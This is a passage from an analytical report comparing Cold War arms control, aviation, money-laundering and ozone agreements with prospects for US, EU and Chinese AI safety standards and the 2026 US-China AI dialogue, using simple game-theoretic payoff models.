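A state had more to gain from breaking limits on missiles than from breaking the rules at sea, because secretly keeping extra missiles would have made it stronger in a war. In 1972 the SALT I agreement limited missile launchers, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited defences against missiles. Each country checked the other with satellites. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The two sides destroyed nearly 2,700 of them and allowed each other's inspectors to confirm it.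 New START, signed in 2010, capped deployed strategic warheads at 1,550 each and allowed up to 18 inspections a year.

The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* argues that arms control treaties worked because they were narrow and had strong verification. Each usually covered a single type of weapon, and verification gave both sides enough confidence that neither felt pressure to cheat first.

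Monitoring didn't prevent all cheating, but it could keep the cheater from gaining an advantage. In 1983 American satellites spotted a giant radar in Siberia, near Krasnoyarsk, that violated the ABM Treaty. The Soviet Union eventually admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle the radar. Because such a radar takes years to build, the United States had plenty of time to complain or respond, but it had no such warning of secret germ laboratories.

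Inspection helps much less when a state openly leaves a treaty. The United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty in 2002 because it wanted to build missile defences. In 2019 it left the INF Treaty after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile. Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. The Quincy Institute says no replacements are in sight.

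China's growing nuclear arsenal has made new limits harder to negotiate. China stayed out of the earlier treaties between Washington and Moscow, but its absence mattered little while its arsenal was small. Now a cap on only the United States and Russia leaves both worrying about China. An AI agreement between the United States and China could face the same problem if another country caught up with them.

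These treaties were equilibria only while the payoffs stayed roughly the same. A new enemy, a new weapon or a new government can change the payoffs, and then a state that has kept its word for decades may do better by leaving. Two of the treaties required six months' notice of withdrawal, which gave the other side time to prepare. Six months could be a long time in an AI race, though it is a short time to build a missile force.

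### Did the agreements change anything?

As with easy standards, a good record of compliance may only show that governments promised what they were going to do anyway. The United States, for example, had given up biological weapons more than two years before it signed the Biological Weapons Convention.

Pedrozo (2012) reports that under the rules at sea, incidents fell from 100 a year to 40 within two years. But Redden and Saunders note that incidents had also dropped from late 1968 to the end of 1969, when there was no agreement, and then risen again. Some of the later fall may therefore have come from better relations. *Incidents at Sea*, Bogart's review of a history by David Winkler, mentions just over 300 reportable incidents with Soviet, Russian and Chinese forces between 1972 and 2016. That is about seven a year, so the two counts can't be based on the same definition and are hard to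 compare.

What happened when relations were bad is better evidence. In April 1980, a few months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States accused Soviet ships and aircraft of breaking the rules eight times around one American ship, the USS *Harlan County*. As Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, recounts, the head of the US Navy considered postponing the annual review in Moscow. A Pentagon lawyer objected that this would give up the very meeting at which the Americans could complain, and the delegation went. (They did turn down the lavish social programme, and their hosts pointed out that it wasn't the Soviet navy that had invaded Afghanistan.)

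Three years later a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, and Soviet ships harassed the American and Japanese crews searching for the wreckage. The United States protested through the procedure in the agreement. The Naval Historical Foundation's *Trust Began with a Lie* (2016) quotes Admiral Sylvester Foley, the commander of the Pacific Fleet, as saying that the Americans told the Soviets to "cut it out" and the Soviets did. This is one admiral's recollection, and nobody knows what would have happened without the agreement. But the two countries were not on good terms, so goodwill is unlikely to explain why the Soviets stopped.

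The agreement also changed what the Americans did. Navy Secretary John Lehman said in 1983 that the Soviets had complained about how American pilots flew up alongside their bombers, and that the United States had changed its procedures. Anyone looking only for governments acting against their interests could easily miss this kind of change. Both navies already wanted fewer collisions, but a young captain still needed a common rule for which signal to send and how close was too close. The yearly meeting let the two sides correct that rule.

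The INF Treaty probably did more than formalise what the United States and the Soviet Union already wanted, since each destroyed working weapons while the other watched. But it depended on a Soviet leader who wanted to end the arms race. The Quincy Institute says that arms control repeatedly slowed and sometimes stopped the two rivals' nuclear programmes. That is plausible, but nobody can know by how much, because we can't observe how the Cold War would have gone without the treaties.

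### How AI differs

Governments owned the warships and missiles in these agreements. Ross (2015) points out that the rules at sea relied on the self-control of ship commanders, but those commanders took orders from the governments that had signed. Most advanced AI, by contrast, is built by private companies. A government could sign a safety standard sincerely and still have to pass laws, fight lawsuits and overcome lobbying before its companies followed it. During that delay, a rival might not be able to tell whether the companies were reluctant or the government had signed in bad faith.

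Private development also makes safety practices easier to share in some ways. Companies publish some of their safety research, and their staff change jobs and meet at conferences, so fewer methods are as secret as a warhead lock. The most valuable ones may still be trade secrets.

AI also earns money, while missiles bring in no revenue and a treaty that limits them can save a government a lot of spending. A company that delays an AI system loses customers to its competitors, and its government loses tax revenue and perhaps a military advantage. This makes c larger than it was for many arms agreements. Commercial use also makes cheating easier to hide, as it does for biological weapons. Satellites can see large data centres, as they can missile silos, but an experiment on a few chips is harder to detect, like work in a germ laboratory.

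AI accidents are also harder for a rival to detect than collisions at sea. When two ships collided, both crews knew. An AI system could behave dangerously inside a company's own network without anyone abroad noticing, so even a dedicated channel for AI incidents between the United States and China would carry only what each side chose to report. The hotline also came after a crisis that had frightened both governments. No AI incident has yet frightened rival leaders as much as the Cuban missile crisis did, and it would be dangerous to wait for one before seeking an agreement.

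Finally, AI changes much faster than states negotiated these agreements. The hotline took five years from first suggestion to signing, and the rules at sea took more than four years from the American offer. Companies replace their best AI systems within months, so a standard that names particular tests could be out of date before anyone signs it. The Cold War agreements had ways to adapt. The two navies extended their rules to protect civilian ships after their first review meeting, and the hotline memorandum let technical agencies on each side settle operating details between themselves. An AI agreement could set the terms that change slowly, such as whom to call and how soon to report an accident, and let engineers from both countries update the tests.

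## When have rival states kept to international standards, and why?

Most arms control agreements have involved two or three governments, while international standards cover nearly every country and a large part of world trade. Enemy states follow thousands of these standards without inspections or threats, mostly because they have little to gain by cheating.

### Rules that enforce themselves

*Why Nations Cooperate* (Stein 1990) distinguishes coordination from collaboration. States need only coordinate on a common railway gauge or telephone standard because, as with Wi-Fi, anyone who departs from it is hurt at once. A state that rejects a common gauge does so openly, hoping to move the others to one it prefers. States need to collaborate when each wants the others to obey a rule that it would rather ignore itself, as in a prisoner's dilemma. Stein argues that such a rule must define cheating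 exactly, and that each state must be able to detect the others' cheating immediately.

A coordination problem can turn into a prisoner's dilemma. Governments agreed on what each part of the radio spectrum was for, and each could then register any free frequency and broadcast on it. The Soviet Union looked for unused shortwave frequencies for its propaganda, and nobody challenged its use of them. But as the number of countries grew and the band filled up, some latecomers feared that they wouldn't get on the air. They would rather broadcast with interference than not broadcast, so the system was no longer self-enforcing.

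Stein is also confident that states in a stag hunt will cooperate as long as each knows that the others prefer mutual cooperation, though they may want a treaty for reassurance, as in the extradition of criminals. In Cooper and colleagues' laboratory stag hunt, however, players without messages never both chose Safe in the later rounds, even though they knew each other's payoffs.

Even when a rule enforces itself, states may fight over its content. In *Global Communications and National Power* (1991), Krasner argues that states negotiating over communications were already on the Pareto frontier, where no state can do better unless another does worse. They disagreed about which good equilibrium to choose, not about how to escape a bad one, and the outcome depended on power. They made no common rules for radio broadcasting or for taking pictures of other countries from satellites, because power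 was lopsided and they disagreed on basic principles. They did make rules for radio frequencies, where no state could settle the matter alone, and changed them as the balance of power shifted.

Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *International "Standards" and International Governance*, also separate coordination problems from prisoner's dilemmas. They add a second distinction, between effects that spread physically or through technology, such as smoke drifting over a border, and effects of governments' own policies, such as lax banking rules that draw business away from stricter neighbours. Abbott and Snidal expect the mix of private and public bodies to vary with the problem. Engineers on a private committee can agree on the shape of a plug, but they have no power over a government that profits from lax rules.

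Standards on civil aviation, money laundering and the ozone layer are better comparisons for AI safety, because compliance was a burden and states could gain by leaving it to others.

### Aviation: losing access to routes

Pilots and air traffic controllers have to understand each other, so they follow the rule on using English on international flights without anyone enforcing it. Standards for maintenance and pilot training need enforcing, because an airline can save money by skimping on them and its passengers can't tell.

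The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets safety standards under a treaty signed in Chicago in 1944. A government that doesn't meet a standard can notify ICAO of the difference instead. Since 1999 ICAO has audited how well its members supervise their airlines, but it can't fine anyone. Countries that airlines want to fly to impose the penalty. As Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) note in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, the United States and others influence safety worldwide by refusing entry to airlines that don't meet their standards.

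Since 1992 the US Federal Aviation Administration has assessed whether foreign governments supervise their airlines to the standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization. If a government fails the assessment, its country's airlines can't add routes to the United States, so even well-run airlines have a reason to press their government for better regulation. The European Union has published a list of banned airlines since 2006.

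These penalties seem to work on countries that want access. The United States downgraded Mexico's aviation safety rating in May 2021 and restored it in September 2023, after Mexico changed its aviation law. The European Union banned every Indonesian airline in 2007 and lifted the last of the bans in 2018, after Indonesia had improved its supervision. Both countries took years to comply, even though the rules were clear.

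Audits can miss a great deal. In June 2020 Pakistan's aviation minister told parliament that 262 of the country's 860 pilots hadn't sat their own licensing exams. Pakistan's investigators had discovered this, not foreign auditors. The European regulator acted only after the fraud was public, but it then barred Pakistan's national airline within days and kept it out until late 2024.

Russia is the clearest case of a major power openly breaking international aviation rules. When Western sanctions in 2022 required foreign leasing companies to take back hundreds of aircraft, Russia registered the aircraft itself and kept flying them, although the Chicago treaty forbids registering an aircraft in two countries at once. ICAO issued a public warning and the United States downgraded Russia's safety rating. But Russian airlines had already lost access to most Western airspace because of the war in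 Ukraine, so the downgrade could do them little further harm.

### Money laundering: a public list and nervous banks

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 set up in 1989, writes recommendations on preventing money laundering. No treaty makes them binding. Countries evaluate each other's laws and enforcement, and FATF publishes the names of those with serious failings. Banks elsewhere then check customers from a listed country more carefully, or drop them, which makes it harder and more expensive for that country's companies to do business abroad.

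In this system, private banks impose most of the penalty to protect themselves, so it doesn't depend on governments agreeing to punish anyone. Economists at the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that when FATF puts a country on its "grey list", capital inflows fall by an average of 7.6% of national income.

FATF's first list, in 2000, named 15 countries and territories, including Israel and Russia. FATF added others the next year, but by the end of 2006 it had removed all the listed countries and territories. Russia, a nuclear power that then wanted closer ties with Western finance, passed new laws to comply with the voluntary standard. It came off the list in 2002 and joined FATF in 2003.

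It is easier to check a country's laws than to check whether people follow them. The political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested whether firms that set up companies obey the rule to identify the real owners. They posed as customers who wanted anonymous companies and emailed thousands of these firms in more than 180 countries. Nearly half the replies didn't ask for proper identification. Firms in tax havens obeyed the rule far more often than firms in rich countries, and American firms were among the most lax.

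That pattern makes sense if the penalty matters. Small tax havens had faced years of threats, while FATF has never put the United States on either of its lists. In 2016 FATF gave the United States its lowest rating on company ownership. Congress passed a law in 2021 that required companies to disclose their owners, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from it. The United States did more than any other country to spread the rules, yet it could ignore an important one because no bank could shun it without serious harm to itself.

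### The Montreal Protocol: when outsiders want in

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 committed its members to cut their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals in refrigerators and aerosols that destroy the ozone layer. A country that stayed out could keep using cheap CFCs and still benefit from the ozone layer that others were protecting. The treaty therefore banned trade in CFCs, and in products that used them, between members and non-members. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* explains that each new member shrank the market open to outsiders, until countries no longer gained by staying out. The economist Scott Barrett sees the trade ban as an important lesson for climate treaties.

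A simplified version of Barrett's model shows where that point comes from. Suppose there are 20 identical countries. Giving up CFCs costs each country 10 more than it gains from its own cuts. Each country's trade in these products with any other country is worth 2 to it. A country that joins gains trade with members but loses trade with countries still outside.

| Countries already in | Trade gained | Trade lost | Cost of giving up CFCs | Net result of joining |
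|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 38 | 10 | −48 |
| 6 | 12 | 26 | 10 | −24 |
| 12 | 24 | 14 | 10 | 0 |
| 15 | 30 | 8 | 10 | +12 |
| 19 | 38 | 0 | 10 | +28 |

Once 13 countries have joined, every other country wants to join and no member wants to leave. Doubling the value of trade lowers this tipping point to 11. Without the trade ban, joining always leaves a country 10 worse off, so no country would join, however many others had.

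But an empty treaty is also an equilibrium, because the first country to join would lose 48. The negotiators reduced this danger by delaying the treaty's start until at least 11 countries, with two-thirds of the world's consumption, had ratified it, so a government could sign without fear of being bound alone. Countries that decide separately whether to make trade conditional on cooperation have no such protection. *The Decision to Link Trade Agreements to the Supply of Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2022) finds that the best these countries can hope for is a coordination game, and that they can't be relied on to reach the better equilibrium.

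DeSombre counted 170 member states in the Montreal Protocol in an early study, and every member of the United Nations has since joined. The trade ban was probably not the only reason. China and India joined only after richer members had agreed in 1990 to help poorer ones pay for substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals, so it is hard to tell how much the threat of the ban would have achieved without the money. DuPont and other producers also had substitutes to sell.

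Compliance with the Montreal Protocol has also been good, and anyone can check the overall result by sampling the air. The Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story* reports the first recorded fall in atmospheric levels of HCFCs, which replaced CFCs and which the treaty is also phasing out. Zaelke (2026), in *How the Montreal Protocol Saved the World Twice*, treats the treaty as evidence that governments can act quickly and effectively on some climate pollutants too.

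Scientists have also detected cheating by measuring the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of CFC-11 had risen since 2012, although new production should have been close to zero. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, where investigators found foam factories using the banned chemical. The Chinese government cracked down and emissions fell again. The culprits seem to have been companies saving money, not a government planning to break the treaty, but even so the cheating took about six years to come to light. A secret AI project leaves no similar trace that scientists could measure from far away.

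### What a trade penalty does to the two-state game

A penalty of this kind depends on there being a careful state to impose it. Take the two-state game with cheap precautions (c = 0.5), and suppose a Safe state can impose a penalty of 2 on a Fast one, perhaps by closing its market. Going Fast against a Safe rival now pays 7 instead of 9. Two Fast states don't penalise each other, so each still gets 4. If p is the probability that the rival chooses Safe, the average payoffs are:

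- Safe: 9.5p + 2.5(1 − p) = 2.5 + 7p
- Fast: 7p + 4(1 − p) = 4 + 3p

Safe is at least as good when p is 37.5% or more. Without the penalty, the required confidence was 75%.

| Situation | Without the penalty | With a penalty of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap precautions | 75% | 37.5% |
| Cheap precautions, and the penalty costs the Safe state 1 | 75% | 50% |
| Expensive precautions (c = 2) | out of reach | 75% |
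| Cheap precautions, but a lead over a Safe rival is worth 11 | out of reach | 75% |

When a lead is worth 11, making safety cheaper can never produce a cooperative equilibrium on its own, but a trade penalty can, as the last row shows, because it reduces the value of the lead. However, mutual Fast remains an equilibrium under all of these penalties. If a regulator took 2 from any state that played Fast, whatever its rival did, Safe would be the better reply even to a Fast rival, with a payoff of 2.5 rather than 2. States that punish each other can't achieve this, because neither is in a position to punish when both are racing.

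The threat also has to be believable. If closing its market lowers a Safe state's payoff by 1 and the rival has already gone Fast, the Safe state does better in a single game by keeping its market open. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, warns that strong trade restrictions may lack both credibility and legitimacy. Putting the restriction in the treaty, as the Montreal negotiators did, makes it harder for a government to back down when it becomes inconvenient.

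### Does high compliance mean that the rules work?

States comply with most international agreements, even though most are weakly enforced. Some scholars concluded that punishment isn't very important. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) reply in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* that high compliance may mean only that the agreements ask for little, because states choose which agreements to make and rarely spend years negotiating rules they expect to break. They compare this to a school orchestra that rehearses less but makes no more mistakes, because it has switched to easier music.

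"Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?" measures the depth of an agreement by how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. In its model, two countries start with tariffs of 100% and would both gain from lower ones, but each is tempted to cheat. A 5% reduction needs only the threat of two periods of punishment. Deeper cuts need longer punishments, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of cooperation. Even the threat of permanent retaliation can't support a cut of more than about 37%.

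Many agreements with good compliance records look shallow. SALT II, the second agreement on long-range nuclear weapons, would have let the two superpowers increase their warheads by 50 to 70%. Downs and colleagues cite economists, including Barrett, who doubted that the Montreal Protocol at first achieved much beyond what countries were already willing to do. Most early cuts in CFC emissions came before ratification. This criticism fits the original treaty, which required only partial cuts, better than the later amendments, which required members to stop producing CFCs.

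Downs and colleagues criticise what is known as the managerial school. Three years earlier, *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) had argued that states tend to keep their agreements and that most breaches aren't deliberate. Negotiating a treaty can change what a government thinks its interests are. Once the treaty exists, following it becomes routine for officials, and anyone who proposes breaking it has to persuade colleagues who would rather not reopen the matter. Breaches often happen because the text is unclear, a government lacks money or skills, or conditions have changed. Chayes and Chayes therefore prefer clearer rules, practical help and transparency over sanctions, which are costly and hard to organise.

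They concede that nobody can measure the general level of compliance, and that "states usually comply" is an assumption for guiding research rather than a finding. One of their examples also helps their critics. Members of the international whaling treaty kept fully to its quotas, but whale numbers crashed because the quotas were too high. An AI standard that tested for the wrong thing could fail in the same way.

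Some good cases support the managerial view. In 1995 Russia admitted that it couldn't stop making CFCs by the deadline. Other members of the Montreal Protocol arranged funding to close its factories, on condition that Russia restricted its exports, and production ended about five years later. Fining a country during an economic collapse would have achieved less. The export limits mattered too, because they stopped Russia from undercutting countries that had complied.

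The money-laundering and world trade rules fit this view less well. American officials can require companies to name their owners. Downs and colleagues find that rich countries broke trade rules to protect politically influential farmers and manufacturers, not because they misunderstood them. When members of the trade system agreed to deeper cuts in the 1990s, they also made it harder for an offender to block retaliation.

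Ambitious limits on weapons have had similar problems. The Washington Naval Treaty, which the great powers negotiated after the First World War, let the United States convert two battle cruisers into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons each, but both came out at nearly 36,000. Japan broke the treaty more systematically and often in secret. The United States missed most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics kept American officials from responding to those they knew of or suspected.

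Oil tankers provide the best evidence on what enforcement adds. From 1954, international rules limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, but tankers discharged 3 to 30 times the limit. In 1978 governments changed the rule to require separate tanks for ballast water, so that tankers no longer filled their oil tanks with seawater and pumped the mixture out. The new equipment was expensive and reduced the space for cargo, yet compliance was almost perfect. Port inspectors could see whether a ship had the tanks and could detain it if it didn't, which cost the owner about $20,000 a day.

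The tanker treaty made compliance easier to see and introduced a credible penalty at the same time, so this case can't separate their effects. It does show that a costly safety standard can work among many countries if they choose a requirement that is easy to inspect and hard to remove. Flag states, where owners register their ships, had little reason to be strict, but ports could enforce the rule without them. The Institute of Directors' *How to Enforce Climate Agreements with Trade Measures* groups the treaty with the Montreal Protocol as agreements that countries can enforce through international markets.

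Deeper agreements tend to have stronger enforcement. Across one set of environmental agreements, the correlation between depth and enforcement was 0.74, where 1 would be a perfect match. This doesn't prove that enforcement made the deeper rules possible, since governments that take a problem seriously may demand both. Downs and colleagues suggest that states may sometimes have to choose between an agreement with many members and a deep one. A small group could exclude countries that would often need to break the rules, then set and enforce a stricter standard.

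### Certifying countries for civilian AI

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager, Ben Harack and colleagues, describes in detail a system for certifying countries and restricting trade with those that aren't certified. The system draws on international rules for aviation, shipping and preventing money laundering. To be certified, a government would have to regulate civilian AI to an agreed minimum standard and enforce its rules.

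Certified countries would then ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. They could also refuse to sell those countries specialised chips and other inputs. Certification could require countries to apply these restrictions. A government that kept trading with an uncertified country would risk losing its own certification, which would make the threat of restrictions more believable and could create a tipping point like the Montreal Protocol's.

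Auditors would inspect governments instead of laboratories. They could check whether a national regulator has enough staff, whether it can stop an unsafe release and whether it has ever done so. But similar checks failed to catch Pakistan's fraudulent pilots, and, like any certificate based on procedures, these audits wouldn't reveal a secret programme.

The hardest part of the import ban may be tracing the products it covers. A port inspector can check a ship's ballast tank, but a customs officer can't tell whether a factory designed a pump with an AI system from an uncertified country. Software crosses borders without passing through a port. The ban would probably work best on AI services sold openly by large companies, since governments can identify and fine those companies.

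The proposal excludes military AI. That makes it easier for great powers to accept but leaves a large gap, because the same training run can produce a system for both offices and armies. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager are more sceptical about standards for this reason. They think national standards are a promising way to govern how people use AI. If France protects its citizens' privacy and America doesn't, for example, the harm falls mostly on Americans. But they think such standards are less viable once states are racing to develop the technology.

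They point out that the European Union, which has gone furthest in regulating AI, trails well behind the United States and China in building it. They also expect standards to be hard to enforce against secretive defence establishments, and governments sometimes write national security exemptions into their own rules. They think standards work better when the countries developing a technology are on good terms. Standards may therefore depend on a separate agreement to restrict the most dangerous AI to a few actors.

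### Would trade penalties work against a leading AI power?

Chayes and Chayes observe that economic sanctions usually succeed against weak and vulnerable countries, and that only major powers can impose them on their own. Aviation and money laundering fit this pattern well. Mexico, Indonesia and dozens of small financial centres changed their rules, while the United States continued to allow anonymous companies.

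A large country has a big home market and can retaliate against those who punish it. In 2025, when the United States raised tariffs and tightened technology controls, China restricted exports of rare earths, metals needed to make cars, electronics and weapons. By the end of October each side had suspended some of its measures. Neither government was trying to enforce a safety standard, but anyone who tried to enforce one against either country could expect a similar response.

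In the two-state game, suppose a leading power depends so little on its rival's market that losing it lowers its payoff by only 0.5. With precautions that lower payoffs only slightly, this penalty reduces the required confidence from 75% to 60%. But if the leading power values a lead at 11, it gets 10.5 from going Fast against a Safe rival and 9.5 from staying Safe, so mutual Safe isn't an equilibrium unless the penalty exceeds 1.5.

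Losing access to advanced chips might be a larger penalty, since so few companies can make them. The United States has restricted their sale to China since 2022. But a penalty encourages compliance only if complying ends it, and China couldn't have regained access by adopting better safety practices, because the controls were meant to slow it down. They also gave China a strong reason to build its own supply, and Emery-Xu and colleagues doubted how long such controls would remain effective. The threat of losing access is also weaker against a country that has already lost it, as with Russia's airlines.

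Companies are easier to influence than their home governments. After two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people, China grounded the model on 11 March 2019 and the European Union followed a day later. The United States, where Boeing is based, at first still considered the aircraft safe but grounded it on 13 March, partly because of new evidence about the second crash. By then, foreign regulators had taken most of the fleet out of service without American consent, and Boeing had to satisfy them before the model could fly in their countries again.

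AI companies also want customers abroad, and Emery-Xu and colleagues note that even countries behind in the technology can impose billion-dollar fines on firms such as Google. A group of countries with large markets could therefore make an American or Chinese company test the products it sells there. These countries would have much less influence over the company's research, or over systems the company uses only at home or builds for its own government.

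Trade penalties look most promising if the United States and China both join the agreement, since few other countries could afford to lose both markets. The two could use trade to penalize each other only by withholding something the other still needed, so the more they separate their economies to prepare for a race, the less either could do to stop the race.

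## Are the major powers converging on common AI standards?

The United States and China already have an AI standard in common. In December 2023, ISO and the IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, the first international AI management standard against which organizations can be certified. Both countries belong to the committee that wrote it, which held its first full meeting in Beijing in 2018, and China has since adopted it as a national standard. But it puts few constraints on a laboratory that wants to move fast, and each country has added its own rules, which address different dangers.

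### A standard for running an organisation

ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, and assess both its own risks and the effects of its systems on people. The organisation must also use internal audits and management reviews to check that it is following its plans. An annex lists 38 controls on subjects such as data quality, record-keeping and telling users about incidents. An organisation can leave out a control if it justifies doing so.

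The standard doesn't set a test that every model must pass or a maximum level of risk. Suppose two laboratories each find that their new model could help someone make a biological weapon. One withholds its model, and the other releases it and records its reasons. In principle, both could keep their certificates. An organisation also chooses which of its activities the certificate covers. Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and several Chinese companies hold certificates, but this is weak evidence that they take the same precautions.

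Even the European Union, which relies heavily on standards, did not consider ISO/IEC 42001 sufficient for its AI Act. The standard lets an organisation manage AI risks in light of its own objectives, while the Act aims to protect people's health, safety and rights. European standards bodies are writing separate standards for the Act. The European Commission requested them in 2023 for delivery by April 2025, but the committees missed the deadline. The EU then postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring, which the standards were meant to support, from August 2026 to at least December 2027.

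### What each power asks of its own developers

The EU could apply its rules for the most capable general-purpose models without waiting for those standards. In July 2025 the Commission published a code of practice, which developers can sign to show they are complying with the Act. Its safety chapter applies mainly to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers must test these models for four dangers: help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. They must also send the EU's AI Office a report on each model, normally by the time they release it.

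Signing is optional, but developers that refuse must still comply with the Act and show their compliance in some other way. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The Commission's August 2025 list of signatories included none of the large Chinese developers.

In 2024, the US government's AI Safety Institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their models before and after release. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 and kept the testing, but no federal law requires developers to take part. The White House accord of September 2026 is also voluntary for the companies. Since January 2026, California has gone further by requiring large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents.

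China is the strictest of the three about testing before release, at least for services open to the public. A company must assess the security of a chatbot and register it with the authorities before launch. Regulators had registered 302 generative AI services by the end of 2024. A national standard lists 31 kinds of risk to test for, many of them political. China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee revised in September 2025, also covers loss of control and help with weapons, but it isn't binding.

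| Practice | European Union | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Developers of the most capable models test for four severe risks | Federal testers examine models by agreement with companies | Public services must pass a security assessment, mostly of what they say |
| Incident reporting | Under the code, within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | In California, within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within hours, for serious cybersecurity incidents of any kind |
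| Security of model weights | The code requires protection against insiders and outside groups | California developers must publish their approach | General rules on network and data security |
| Limits on development | No cap on size or speed, but signatories must stop if they judge the risk unacceptable | No general cap | No general cap |

The first two rows differ much more than they appear to. In the Chinese test, assessors put at least 1,000 sample questions to a model, and at least 90% of its answers must be acceptable, so a model can give 100 bad answers out of 1,000 and still pass. That threshold might be good enough for offensive remarks, but it would be useless for weapons instructions, where a single detailed answer could be a disaster. American officials would therefore learn almost nothing from a passing result about the risks that worry Americans most.

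A common standard on securing model weights would mostly protect American companies' secrets, because many of the best Chinese models are open-weight and anyone can already download them. China might still accept the standard to protect its unreleased models, but it would hardly see it as a concession by the United States.

The last row is almost empty, even though limits on speed would reduce the danger most in Gan's model of competing companies. The three powers' rules cover things their developers might want to do anyway, such as finding faults, and things their governments want for domestic reasons, such as controlling political speech. None of the three has set a general limit on how fast its own companies may advance.

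### The institutes that test models

Governments have also tried to agree on how to test AI models. In 2024 ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan, Singapore and the EU, formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. They have jointly tested the same models in several languages and found that small differences in method can change the results. These differences matter because a safety threshold is of little use if two laboratories can get different scores for the same model.

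China isn't a member, but in February 2025 several Chinese institutions set up a counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association. Meanwhile, the existing institutes moved away from the language of safety. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute that month. When the American institute became CAISI in June 2025, the Commerce Department told it to guard American companies against burdensome foreign regulation and help ensure American dominance of international AI standards.

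Safety testing can become part of the rivalry. In September 2025, CAISI reported that a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for American models. The finding may well be right, and it is useful to anyone considering DeepSeek's model. But China is unlikely to accept safety scores from an institute with a mandate to promote American technology, and the United States would be just as suspicious of scores from a Chinese institute.

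### The talks of September 2026

The American and Chinese governments held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden, and then let them lapse. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that President Trump and President Xi agreed to a new round at their Beijing summit in May 2026. Former American officials thought the talks would be valuable partly for the insight they would give Washington into China's progress and vulnerabilities. A government can want that insight without wanting to slow down, so attending the talks isn't much evidence of restraint.

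On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng met in New York to prepare for Xi's state visit. Their teams discussed a communication channel for AI concerns, according to *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China as officials set stage* (eNCA, 2026). *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that, under the proposal, each side would notify the other of AI incidents that threatened national security. It also reports accusations of AI theft, which suggest that the two sides distrust each other.

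Xi met Trump at the White House on 24 September. He told Trump that the two countries could continue their AI dialogue and work together to prevent misuse, and that humans should stay in control of the technology, according to 新华社's *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (2026). Each government then announced the results in its own words, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes:

| | White House | Chinese government |
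|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| New channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |

Trump uses "super intelligence" as his preferred name for AI in general. He doesn't necessarily mean a system that far surpasses people, as researchers who model races to ASI do. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, the leaders agreed to use the term. The Chinese statement used only "AI". The difference may be only one of wording, but it could matter for the incident channel, because an official could decide that a fraud committed with an ordinary chatbot was an AI incident but not a superintelligence one.

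The US-China summit didn't produce a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit*). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two sides agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. Some analysts thought these working-level contacts would make the relationship more durable than friendship between two leaders could. However, Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted the United States to keep its lead.

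### What should set off an alert?

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he wanted the US and China to keep competing while working together to reduce risks, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected them to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026), as well as practices for keeping human judgment in command. This is very close to the proposal that rivals should share methods for developing AI safely, but it was an American official's expectation. China's public summary didn't list testing before release or human control over decisions as areas of work, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

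The incident channel was just as vague. By 17 November neither government had publicly explained who would staff it, which incidents it would cover or what should happen after an alert. Christopher LaRoche, cited by EconoTimes, compares the channel with Cold War crisis contacts and argues that Washington and Beijing lack shared criteria for when to send a warning. Without such criteria, one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

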